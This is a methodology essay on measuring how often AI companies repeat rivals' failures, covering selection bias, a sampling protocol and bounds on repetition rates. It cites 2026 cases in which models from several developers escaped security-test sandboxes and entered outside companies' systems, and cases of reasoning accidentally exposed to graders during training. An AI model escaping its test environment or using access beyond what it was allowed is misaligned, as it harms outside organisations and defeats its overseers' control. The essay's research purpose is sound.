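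Repeated failures are easier to remember because news of a repeat usually retells the original. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had entered outside companies' systems during security tests, nine days after OpenAI disclosed something similar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) refers to the earlier case in its headline and discusses OpenAI in its second sentence. When the same thing emerged about Google in September, TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) recounted the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases. Someone following the news would have read about OpenAI's failure repeatedly, but when rivals avoid a failure, there is no new incident to prompt reporters to retell the original.

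Repeated failures would be easier to find even if journalists didn't favor patterns, because they offer more chances to be noticed. If each event has a 15 percent chance of reaching a list, a failure that happened at three companies has a 39 percent chance of being listed at least once (1 − 0.85³).

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true share of failures that at least one rival repeated. Let a be the chance that a repeated failure enters a list, and b the chance that an unrepeated one does. The share of repeated failures on the list is then

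pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the share of all failures that are both repeated and listed, and the denominator is the share that are listed. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and that p is 0.20, a is 0.90 and b is 0.15. The list then includes 180 of the 200 failures that rivals repeated and 120 of the 800 that they did not. Repeated failures therefore make up 60 percent of its 300 entries, which is three times the true rate of 20 percent, even if every entry is accurate.

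For a given p, the share of repeats on the list depends only on the ratio of a to b. If both were half as large, the list would have 150 entries, and 60 percent would still be repeats. A longer list is therefore no more accurate unless it adds unrepeated failures at a higher rate than repeated ones. With the true share of repeats, p, still at 20 percent, the list would show 33 percent if repeated failures were twice as likely as unrepeated ones to be listed, and 11 percent if they were half as likely. If unrepeated failures were never listed (b = 0), the list would show 100 percent for any p above zero.

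### How one disclosure makes rivals search their own records

A public failure also prompts other companies to look harder for the same fault. Suppose five of ten rivals have had the fault for a year without knowing it, and each of the five has a 10 percent chance of discovering and reporting it in a normal year. That would produce an average of one report every two years. Now suppose a competitor discloses the fault and all ten rivals check for it, using checks that find it 80 percent of the time. If the companies publish what they find, about four reports would appear within weeks. They would look like a sudden wave of repeats, even though the faults existed before the disclosure.

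The security-test cases of 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic responded by starting a review of its own tests on 23 July. It went through the records of 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs. It published them on 30 July.

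The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, about three months before OpenAI's disclosure. Neither Anthropic nor the two affected organizations it had been able to reach by then had noticed the incidents. They had failed the detection filter until OpenAI's disclosure led to their discovery.

Google's events were also months old when they became public. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) dates them to May. They happened during tests run by Irregular, an outside security firm that had also supplied the test environment in Anthropic's case. Irregular told Reuters, the newspaper's source, that it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted, probably led to the notices. Google seems to have learned of its failure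 from Irregular, not from its own search. The public learned of it on 18 September from The Wall Street Journal.

Meta disclosed its case in August. It also involved a test by Irregular, but neither The Straits Times nor TechSpot says when the event happened, so based on their reports it could have begun before or after OpenAI's disclosure.

The other 2026 case concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before answering. Developers read it to look for signs of misbehavior. A model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so developers try to hide the reasoning from graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. In its risk report on Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026, Anthropic said it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders in about 8 percent of training episodes. The error also affected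 two earlier models.

OpenAI then reported the same mistake. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw OpenAI's report in draft, says that OpenAI had built a system to automatically detect accidental grading of a model's chain of thought and ran it on past training runs. In one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored only 1.5 percent of the training examples, which may be why nobody had noticed.

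There is much less evidence here that one company's disclosure caused the other's search. Redwood Research mentions Anthropic's error as context but does not claim that it prompted OpenAI to look. OpenAI might have started building its detection system before it heard about Anthropic's trouble. The review also gives no start dates for the errors OpenAI found by scanning past training runs, so they could have been made before or after Anthropic's report.

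The starting point is also uncertain, because Anthropic had already reported a much smaller error of the same kind with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If that report counts as the original disclosure, more of OpenAI's training would fall after it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the dates of the affected training runs.

The table shows what is known about each company. It describes the security-test failure by its visible event, models entering outside companies' systems.

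| Company | When the failure began | How it came to light | When the public learned | Did the first disclosure prompt the search? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security tests** | | | | | |
| OpenAI | Not needed | Not needed | 21 July 2026 | Not applicable | Original failure |
| Anthropic | April 2026 for the earliest incident | Review of its own test records | 30 July 2026 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Already-present failure |
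| Meta | Undated | Undocumented | August 2026 | Undocumented | Unknown |
| Google | May 2026 | Notice from Irregular | 18 September 2026 | Probably, through Anthropic's review | Already-present failure |
| **Graded reasoning** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | Not needed | Not needed | 2026, in its Mythos risk report | Not applicable | Original failure |
| OpenAI | Undated | Automated scan of past training runs | 2026, after Anthropic | No evidence either way | Unknown |

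Anthropic does not give individual dates for its other two incidents. But it began its review and stopped its security tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so a true repeat would have had to begin within those two days.

There is no confirmed repeat of OpenAI's security-test failure at Anthropic, Meta or Google, although the order of the headlines between July and September made it look as if the failure had spread to three companies that ignored a warning. Based on the start dates, at least two of the three had the failure before there was any warning. Anthropic appears on the list because it took the warning seriously and checked, while a competitor that never looked would not appear at all.

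A narrower description would change which company's failure counts as the original. Anthropic stresses that OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. If the failure is "a test environment had an open connection that nobody knew about", Anthropic's disclosure becomes the original, and Google's case still counts as one that already existed at the time. Irregular also said that Google's incident involved the same issue as the other developers' incidents. The apparent repeats may therefore be largely one supplier's mistake, which several companies failed to catch.

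### Why repeats go missing

Some repeats never enter a record because they are too routine to make the news, such as the four-hundredth robotaxi to hit a parked car. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for self-driving vehicle incidents on American roads that caused injury or property damage, and found four in 2024 and four in 2025. The federal road safety regulator, which requires companies to report such crashes, recorded 526 in 2024 and 975 in 2025.

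The public database held less than 1 percent of the reported crashes in both years. It also missed an 85 percent rise in reported crashes, mostly from crashes that damaged property but injured no one. These figures combine companies' repeats of their own failures with repeats of their rivals', but news coverage undercounts both.

Contributors' habits may add to the problem. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident once new ones had nothing interesting to add. That makes sense for documenting a single event, but an article that mentions in passing that a second company had the same fault could easily seem to add nothing new. In the shared-chat case, Reddit users discussed a repeat, DeepSeek's exposed chats, in 2025, but the press didn't cover it until July 2026.

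Companies also keep quiet about failures. TechSpot reports that Google did not go public when Irregular informed it in late July, so the newspaper story came about seven weeks later. Google made sure the three affected companies knew, but someone counting the cases at the end of August would have found three developers instead of four.

Companies' legal duty to inform investors adds little to the record. In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, companies reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7 percent) in their securities filings. The filings exist to protect investors, so a company can leave out a harm to the public that costs it nothing. The databases also get little directly from the companies. The AI Incident Database tags articles that contain an official response, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of the tagged articles did not meet the database's own definition of an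 official response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators or other outsiders.

Unreported failures also distort comparisons between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the record for accidentally grading their models' reasoning because they published the mistake. Outsiders could not have discovered it, since it happened inside the companies' training systems. A third developer that made the same mistake and said nothing would look the same as one that never made it. Before OpenAI's report, outside researchers who criticized Anthropic's error had applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, a mistaken belief that was reasonable given the public evidence.

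Private fixes can permanently hide a shared failure. Irregular told Reuters in September that it had resolved all known issues on its side weeks earlier. If Irregular had found the open connection first and closed it quietly, the failure would have ended at several developers on the same day, and perhaps nobody outside would have known about it. Google's test of a Nest camera that mistook some Black people for animals also nearly stayed private.

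A private fix can also make a later failure look like the first of its kind. If developer A secretly fixes a fault in March and developer B has the same fault in public in June, B's failure is recorded as the original. A then appears to have avoided the problem or learned from B, although it failed first and did not share what it learned.

### Which way the error runs

The formula above assumes that a list correctly marks which of its failures rivals repeated. If some repeats go unreported, a repeated failure can be on the list and still look like a one-off. Let c be the share of listed repeated failures for which the list includes at least one of the repeats. The share that appears repeated is then

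pac / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With the earlier numbers and c equal to one third, 180 of the 300 failures on the list were repeated, but only 60 look repeated. The apparent repeat rate is therefore 20 percent, which matches the true rate only because the two errors cancel. If c were one quarter, the apparent rate would be 15 percent, which is too low.

These quantities all vary from one failure to another. A sensational failure at a famous company probably has a high a and a high c, since reporters will look for it at every competitor. Minor crashes have a low c once the novelty wears off. For mistakes inside training, the quantities depend on whether developers choose to publish.

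Reporting of the same kind of failure also changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues counted American incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matches for 2024 and 17 for 2025, while the OECD's monitor had 8 and 55. They estimate that the number of Americans using chatbots for emotional support grew by only about 40 percent, from 64 million to 88 million. They classify the harm as escalating, but with low to medium confidence, and suggest that the 2024 numbers were low because awareness was limited. Over those two years, the AI Incident Database may have exaggerated the growth in this kind of failure and missed the growth in another.

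Comparing trends instead of totals only partly solves this problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a steady reporting bias has little effect on whether harm appears to be rising or falling. A database that always captures 1 percent of crashes would still show the right trend. But the method fails when a viral story changes how much gets reported. A first public failure can be such a story because it prompts companies and reporters to look for similar failures, so counts of repeats are least reliable just after it.

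Whether published records overcount or undercount repeats therefore has to be measured for each kind of failure. This was possible for self-driving cars because the database could be checked against a mandatory record. Most kinds of AI failure have no such record, so someone would have to sample disclosed failures and check each rival for the same failure. Until then, the same published figure is consistent with very different true rates. A list in which 60 percent of failures look repeated could come from a true rate of 20 percent, if 90 percent of repeated failures and 15 percent of unrepeated ones were listed and every repeated failure was marked as such. It could also come from a true rate of 90 percent, if repeated and unrepeated failures were equally likely to be listed and a third of the repeated ones looked like one-offs.

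## How to build a fair sample of disclosed failures

To build a fair sample, researchers decide which failures and rivals to count before anyone looks at what happened next. The protocol below suits a team of about four people. Two choose the failures and gather evidence, and the other two judge the outcomes without knowing the study's hypothesis.

The team studies pairs, each made up of one original failure and one exposed rival. Forty failures with six exposed rivals each make 240 pairs. If each pair takes two hours to research, the work takes 480 hours, or twelve weeks full-time for one person, so forty failures is realistic for a small team.

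### Step 1: Choose a source of original failures

Original failures are public by definition, so the source only needs to be good at capturing public failures, including those that few people noticed.

Incident databases are the easiest source to use. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can download, had 1,460 incidents at the latest count in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. But it reflects the interests of a few people. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named contributors had submitted about half of its incidents by May 2024.

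The OECD's monitor is about six times as large, but users can download only 100 results at a time, and many entries are duplicates or general articles about a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a search of the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases were left after the researchers removed duplicates and trend articles.

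Companies' post-mortems and system cards cover failures that no reporter could have found, such as the training errors that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026. But these documents have no common index, and each company decides what to include. A sample drawn only from them would mostly contain failures from the most open companies.

Mandatory reports would be less selective, but the public cannot see them. *A pragmatic classification framework* reviews the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities if they involve "high-risk" systems, and to the EU's AI Office if they involve the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Officials do not have to publish or combine these reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers, is limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and does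 not require public disclosure. A similarly narrow New York law takes effect in 2027.

A report that only a regulator can read doesn't warn rivals, so it could not be a source of original failures for the sample. If regulators let researchers see it, it could reveal repeats that the press missed.

| Source | What it offers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Many companies, easy to search | Few contributors; mostly American and English-language cases; almost no internal failures |
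| Post-mortems and system cards | Internal failures, often with causes and dates | Only companies that publish; no common index |
| EU and California reports | Could include failures the press missed | Not public; only serious or catastrophic cases |

A small team would do best to draw half its sample from the AI Incident Database and half from documents published by a fixed list of developers. The team should report the results for each half separately, because a combined figure would hide any difference between failures that journalists found and failures that companies disclosed.

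### Step 2: Draw failures by date and a fixed rule

The failures must be old enough for rivals to have had time to repeat them. A team starting in December 2026 could use failures that became public between January 2023 and May 2024. That leaves two years to watch rivals, plus six months for late reports to appear.

The relevant date for an original failure is that of its first public report, which is usually easy to find. The date a failure began is needed only for rivals, and it can be impossible to establish. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use.

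The team then removes events that do not qualify, such as scams in which an AI tool worked as its developer intended. It puts the remaining failures in random order and takes the first forty. It should publish the list, the rule and the order before researching any rival, so that nobody can quietly drop a failure because every rival avoided it.

Some of the entries drawn will be later cases of an older failure. The team should discard these and draw replacements, because studying the original failure instead would bring back selection bias. For example, shared chats appeared in search results at six companies, including twice at Anthropic. If a database had an entry for each of these seven events, this substitution would give the shared-chat failure seven chances of being selected, while a failure that every rival avoided would have only one. The team only has to look at earlier events to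 decide whether an entry is the first of its kind, so this check does not reveal what rivals did afterwards.

The database's labels are little help with this check. Its editors have a category for "variants" of a known incident, but Paeth and colleagues define a variant as involving the same AI system, so the label does not connect one company's failure to a rival's.

A purely random draw is simple, but it might include only one or two famous failures. Rivals are more likely to hear of famous failures, and reporters are more likely to look for repeats of them. The alternative is to sort the failures into famous and obscure, draw 20 from each group, and weight the results by the groups' true sizes to calculate the overall rate. This takes more work, but it shows whether fame affects the rate.

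The team can measure a failure's fame by counting the news articles about it in the first 30 days after disclosure. Total coverage would be misleading, because a later repeat brings new coverage to the original failure.

### Step 3: List the exposed rivals

Someone who has not yet searched for repeats should list the exposed rivals for each failure. The list should start from a fixed rule, such as taking the ten chatbots with the most users on the day of disclosure.

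A longer list of companies covers more of the industry, but it includes small companies that nobody writes about, and most of those will be recorded as "unknown". A shorter list of market leaders produces more definite outcomes, but the results apply only to market leaders. The shorter list is better for a small team, as long as the study states this limit.

Evidence of exposure should come from launch posts, archived help pages and release notes, which companies write whether or not anything goes wrong. A company that left out a risky function as a precaution, as Apple probably did with gorillas, stays on the list.

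Some rivals share a supplier, as several developers did with the security firm Irregular. The team should mark such pairs, because one supplier's mistake can look like several repeats.

### Step 4: Set the follow-up period

The follow-up period is the time after the original failure when the team watches rivals for a repeat. It should be the same length for every failure, since a failure watched for longer has more time to recur.

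A short follow-up period lets the team include recent failures but misses slow repeats. OpenAI added its option to make shared chats searchable 19 months after the Bard leak, so a one-year period would have missed it. A very long period limits the study to products that may no longer resemble current ones. No practical period would include Facebook's "Primates" error, which came to light six years after Google's similar error. Two years is a reasonable compromise, and the team can also report how many repeats began in the first year.

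Searches should continue after the sample period ends, because failures are often disclosed late. The software in *A pragmatic classification framework* allows three months for late reports. Google's security-test failure took about four months to become public, so six months is safer.

The team should include products that launch during the follow-up period. Excluding them would be simpler, but it would remove some of the best evidence, since a company that launches after a rival's failure can design its product with the warning in mind. The team should track each product from the day it could first have the same failure, which may be later than its launch. For example, Grok came out in November 2023, but users probably could not share chats by link until January 2025.

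If a company withdraws a product, the team stops watching it on that date and keeps the outcome recorded up to then. Dropping withdrawn products would distort the sample, since the failure may be why a company withdrew its product. The team should record how many months it watched each product, because eight months without a failure is weaker evidence of avoidance than 24.

### Writing the question down with SORT

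The team can now put these choices into one precise question for each failure. *A pragmatic classification framework* proposes a method called SORT, which combines the subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe in a standard sentence: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The idea comes from PICO, a template that doctors use to turn a clinical problem into a question they can research.

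The table applies SORT to shared chats in search results, with Google's Bard as the original failure.

| Part | What it specifies | Shared chats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Developers of public chatbots, other than Google |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the failure | Letting users publish chats by link or on a public feed |
| Risk event | What to count | Published chats appeared in search results, and the exposure began after Bard's became public |
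| Timeframe | When to count it | 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2025 |

The question concerns developers other than Google whose public chatbots let users publish chats by link or on a public feed. How many of them had those chats appear in search results between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2025, through an exposure that began after Bard's became public?

Someone who disagrees with the answer can now point to the part of the question they would change. For example, they might exclude public feeds, which would remove Meta. A question can also be too narrow. *A pragmatic classification framework* lists partial matches greatly outnumbering full ones as a warning sign. That would happen here if the risk event were defined to include Google's exact cause, a wrongly set noindex instruction.

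How an opportunity for failure is defined needs the most care, because it determines the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues classified self-harm linked to chatbots in the United States as escalating when they measured exposure by the number of people using chatbots for emotional support. *A pragmatic classification framework*, by the same team, instead counts conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that these conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with bad chatbot responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the share of bad responses fell, it classifies the harm as mitigating.

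The two papers also measured harm differently, and the second applies OpenAI's ChatGPT figures to all chatbots, so neither result is well established. Even so, a researcher who chose the denominator after seeing the data could have published either conclusion.

### Step 5: Search for outcomes and test the products

Every pair should get the same search, whatever the company's reputation. For example, the researcher could spend the same amount of time on news archives, incident databases, the company's own documents and user forums, changing only the company's name in the search terms. Otherwise, people search harder for failures at companies they already distrust.

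The researcher should save the search terms, search date and database version. In two papers, Mengesha's team counted self-harm incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database and found 17 matches in one and 12 in the other. Without a record of each search, readers cannot tell why two counts differ.

Even a careful news search will miss failures. A team that used the SORT question above and stopped searching in March 2026, six months after the follow-up period ended, would probably have missed DeepSeek's exposed chats unless it also searched Reddit.

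Testing the product directly is a better check. For shared chats, a test could work as follows.

1. Create an account on each rival's chatbot and share a conversation that contains an invented phrase found nowhere else on the web.
2. Post the link on a public page so that search engines can find it.
3. Search for the invented phrase every week for two months and save the results.
4. Repeat the procedure with a page that is open to search engines.

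The last step is to check that the test worked. If the open page is also missing from the results, the search engine has probably not visited the public page, so a clean result for the chatbot is uninformative.

Other failures need other tests, such as the same set of photographs for every photo app or the same long conversation for every chatbot. The team should test the product that customers use, since Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently through the API. Before seeing any results, the team should also decide how many attempts to make, because otherwise it may stop early when a favored company is doing well.

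The team should test products with and without reported failures. If the tests find failures that the news search missed, the team can estimate how many repeats the press overlooks. But a clean result for a product with a reported failure may only mean that the company has since fixed the problem.

A test also shows only how the product behaves on the day of the test. A chatbot that passes in December 2026 may have failed in 2024, and one that fails may have started failing after the follow-up period ended. If archived pages or dated complaints don't show how the chatbot behaved during the follow-up period, the outcome is "unknown".

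Outsiders cannot test for a failure inside a training process, so the team can send every rival the same short letter asking whether it checked for the failure, when, and what it found. A company that doesn't reply counts as "unknown", however good its reputation.

### Step 6: Have two people code the outcomes

Two coders should independently assign one of the five outcomes to each pair. They should receive the dated evidence and the definitions, but not the study's hypothesis. A coder who knows the hypothesis is that companies never learn may code an ambiguous case as a repeat. The coders should judge the pairs in random order, so that a run of repeats of one failure does not influence how they judge the next pair.

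Hiding the company names is harder because many cases are famous. After the coding, the team can ask the coders what they think the study was meant to prove. If they guess correctly, the team should report that.

The percentage of cases on which coders agree can be misleading. If each coder independently marks 90 percent of pairs "unknown" and 10 percent "repeat", they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

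In *A pragmatic classification framework*, human raters decided whether incidents matched a monitoring question, using a shuffled sample that did not show the software's answers. Their average kappa was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm, which are moderate and substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. Choosing among five outcomes is harder, so a kappa of 0.5 would be unsurprising.

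On both topics, the raters agreed more often about whether the harmful event had occurred than about whether the incident involved the right subject. This suggests that coders could disagree more about whether a rival was exposed than about the failure itself. The coders should record separately whether the rival was exposed, whether the failure matched and when it began, so the team can see where they disagreed. A third person can settle the disputes, but the team should calculate kappa from the coders' original answers.

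An AI model could serve as a third coder to flag doubtful cases, but it should not replace either human coder, even if the team is short of people. In the same test, a model agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with each other, with average kappas of 0.69 and 0.81. But the researchers ran one model once, and they suspect that one rater may have seen its answers, because that rater and the model agreed perfectly. A model's training data may also include which companies later failed, and its developer may be one of the companies in the study.

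### Self-driving crash reports as a model

Crashes of automated vehicles in the United States are the only AI failures with a nearly complete public count. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required named companies to report these crashes since 2021. The current version of its order took effect in June 2025. It covers 106 companies, including makers of driver-assistance systems that require a human to stay alert, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). In May 2026 the agency sought approval for another three years of reporting, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

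For fully automated systems, a company must report a crash if the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report the crash if it killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an airbag, required a tow truck, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It has until the middle of the next month to report any other crash that damaged property, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

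These criteria, such as whether an airbag inflated, leave little room for interpretation. NHTSA also publishes the data every month, while the EU and California are not required to do the same with their AI incident reports.

The system still has gaps. Until 2025, every company had to file a monthly report even if it had no crashes, but NHTSA dropped that requirement to reduce paperwork. A study of avoidance needs those dated statements that nothing happened, because news coverage lacks them. Companies may also ask to keep three fields confidential, including the description of the crash, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Without the description, coders may be unable to tell whether two companies' cars crashed for the same reason.

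The biggest gap is mileage, which NHTSA does not require companies to report. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may report more crashes than another simply because its cars drive many more miles. NHTSA has declined to add mileage because it uses the reports to look for defects and does not intend them for comparing companies.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, shows how much work it takes to calculate a fair crash rate. The researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records. They then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they did not belong, such as those off public roads. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, they judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22 percent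 to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

Waymo now publishes crash counts for 271.3 million driverless miles, along with a list that lets outsiders match those counts to NHTSA's reports. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by publishing how many long conversations its users had and in how many of them something went wrong.

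Even a good count of failures can mislead when reporting rules change. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates that crashes of automated vehicles nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, so part of that drop may come from the rule change. The rate also depends on total mileage, which the researchers had to estimate from scattered industry figures. A study that compares rivals before and after such a change should count only the kinds of crashes that both versions of the rule cover.

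### Objections to the protocol

The date range may contain too few suitable failures to sample. Many database entries describe scams, deepfakes and other misuse, and many of the rest will be later cases of an older failure. If the team finds only thirty suitable failures, it should include them all or extend the range further back.

The study should not loosen the definition of a failure to get more cases, since that also makes repeats easier to find. The 240 pairs contain less information than 240 independent pairs would, because six rivals facing the same failure have a lot in common. A single failure that all six repeated would add six repeats to the total. The study should therefore report the number of failures as prominently as the number of pairs, and should not give separate rates for very small groups. The software in *A pragmatic classification framework* similarly does not estimate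 a trend when either period has fewer than three full matches.

Old outcomes may reveal little about current products because products change quickly. The photo apps that reporters tested in 2023, for example, may work quite differently now. The best way to address this is to study new failures as they happen. When a company discloses a failure, the team tests every exposed rival within a few days and again every three months for two years. The first test shows whether the rival already had the failure, and the later ones narrow down when a repeat began. This takes at least two years to produce results, but the team no longer has to guess when repeats started. It could begin this work while it analyzes older failures.

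The hardest problem is that companies may refuse to cooperate for fear of lawsuits. McGregor notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result. But McGregor recommends that companies' lawyers help turn internal incident records into engineering requirements. A researcher could ask a company for one of these requirements and the date it took effect. That would show the company took a precaution without asking it to admit that anyone was hurt.

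The companies that agree to answer probably have the best records, so the study should report their results separately from those of companies that did not reply.

Insurers may be able to get information that researchers cannot, because they can make disclosure a condition of coverage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers build a shared incident database from public records and policyholders' private data. They also call for mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and for a voluntary, anonymous reporting system, modeled on aviation's and run by NIST, the American standards agency.

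Anonymous reports would reveal failures that companies now keep private, but they would not show which rival had repeated which failure. NIST could solve this by giving each company a permanent code number. Researchers could then track "company 14" across failures without knowing its name, although some readers would probably guess which company it was because there are so few large developers.

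## How to calculate a repetition rate, with a worked example

A repetition rate is the share of rivals that repeated a failure, out of those that could have. Coders first assign one of the five outcomes to each pair of an original failure and a rival. The basic arithmetic then takes minutes, but choosing the right denominator and judging how far to trust the answer are harder.

This example uses one invented sample throughout. Suppose a team uses a fixed rule to select 40 original failures and checks the same four rivals for each one, giving 160 failure-rival pairs.

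| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Not exposed | 60 |
| Already-present failure | 10 |
| Repeat | 15 |
| Avoidance | 45 |
| Unknown | 30 |
| Total | 160 |

### Choosing the denominator

The 60 pairs in which the rival was not exposed should not count, because those rivals could not have repeated the failure. Including them would lower the rate to 15 out of 160, or 9 percent, and adding a rival with no comparable products would lower it further.

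The 10 already-present failures should not count as repeats either. Counting them would give 25 out of 70, or 36 percent, but would include failures that were present before rivals had any warning. The team can report them separately.

This leaves 90 pairs, of which 60 have a known outcome. The repetition rate among known outcomes is 15 out of 60, or 25 percent.

### What the unknown outcomes could hide

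If all 30 unknown pairs were avoidances, the rate would be 15 out of 90, or 17 percent. If they were all repeats, it would be 45 out of 90, or 50 percent. The true rate for these 90 pairs must lie between the two.

Such limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who proposed this treatment of missing data in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by separating what the data reveal from what they do not. For the invented sample, the calculation is

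rate = (60/90 × 0.25) + (30/90 × r)

Here r is the repetition rate among the unknown pairs, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The gap between the bounds therefore always equals the share of missing outcomes, in this case 33 percentage points.

| Repetition rate among the 30 unknown pairs | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 25%, as among the known pairs | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
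| 100% | 50% |

A bigger sample would reduce sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having drawn these 40 failures and not others, but it would not bring the bounds closer together if a third of its outcomes were still unknown. If the pairs are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 25 percent figure runs from 16 to 37 percent, and it would shrink as the sample grew.

To get a single figure, the team has to assume something about the unknown pairs. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A common assumption is that data are missing at random, which here means that unknown pairs include the same share of repeats as known ones. That is doubtful because avoidances and minor repeats both tend to go unrecorded, so the estimated rate could be too high or too low.

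Checking a random sample of the unknown pairs is more convincing than assuming how they turned out. The team could draw 10 of the 30 by lot and investigate them much more thoroughly. If 4 were repeats and 6 were avoidances, the best estimate would be 12 repeats among the 30, which would make the overall rate 27 out of 90, or 30 percent. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the team would have no reason to think they differed systematically from the other 20.

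Some researchers find bounds too wide to be useful. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran came to this view after helping to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) objects that reporting only the bounds can omit what the data establish about part of the population, and recommends reporting that result as well as the bounds. For the invented sample, that means reporting 25 percent among known outcomes and bounds of 17 to 50 percent.

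Bounds calculated from real data can be much wider. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) logged 118 failures by AI agents that maintained a personal collection of documents and scripts, and recorded which ones came back after a fix. The agents repeated their own system's failures rather than a rival's, but the calculation is the same. Of the 118 failures, 39 recurred, 8 did not, and 71 had unknown outcomes. The recurrence rate is 83 percent among the 47 known outcomes. Across all 118, it would be 33 percent if none of the unknown failures recurred and 93 percent if all of them did.

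The 83 percent is probably too high. The study counted a recurrence as soon as it happened, but counted a failure as gone only if at least seven days had passed since the fix. For 53 of the 71 unknown cases, the study ended before seven days had passed. A study of rivals would have the same bias if it recorded repeats immediately but avoidances only after two years.

### Counting rivals or counting failures

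The 25 percent rate is a share of pairs. The share of failures that recur at one or more rivals can be much higher. Suppose each failure has four exposed rivals, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of repeating it. All four avoid the failure about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so about 68 percent of failures recur at least once.

In the same imaginary industry, at least three of the four rivals avoid the failure in 74 percent of cases. Most failures can therefore recur even though most rivals avoid each one. Someone worried about harm to the public may care more about whether a failure recurs at all, but judging whether companies learn requires the rate per rival.

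The share of failures that recur also rises with the number of rivals. If each rival still repeats 25 percent of failures, 44 percent recur when there are two rivals, 82 percent when there are six and 94 percent when there are ten. An industry can therefore seem to be getting worse at learning only because new companies have joined it.

These figures assume the rivals are independent. Suppose the 60 known pairs in the invented sample come from 20 failures with three rivals each. The 15 repeats could be five failures that all three rivals repeated, or 15 failures that one rival each repeated. The rate per rival is 25 percent in both cases, but the share of failures that recurred is 25 percent in the first and 75 percent in the second. The team should therefore count the failures that recurred directly instead of calculating their share from the rate per rival.

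### Why related pairs contain less information

Because rivals facing the same failure tend to have similar outcomes, the repetition rate is less certain than the number of pairs suggests. A standard correction divides the number of pairs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per failure, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one failure are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. With three pairs per failure and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 known pairs contain as much information as 30 independent ones, so the confidence interval widens from 16–37 percent to 13–43 percent.

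Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in their registry of incidents involving AI agents. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involved actual harm. The interval around that figure was 20 to 29 percent when they treated the records as independent, but 15 to 38 percent when they grouped records from the same website.

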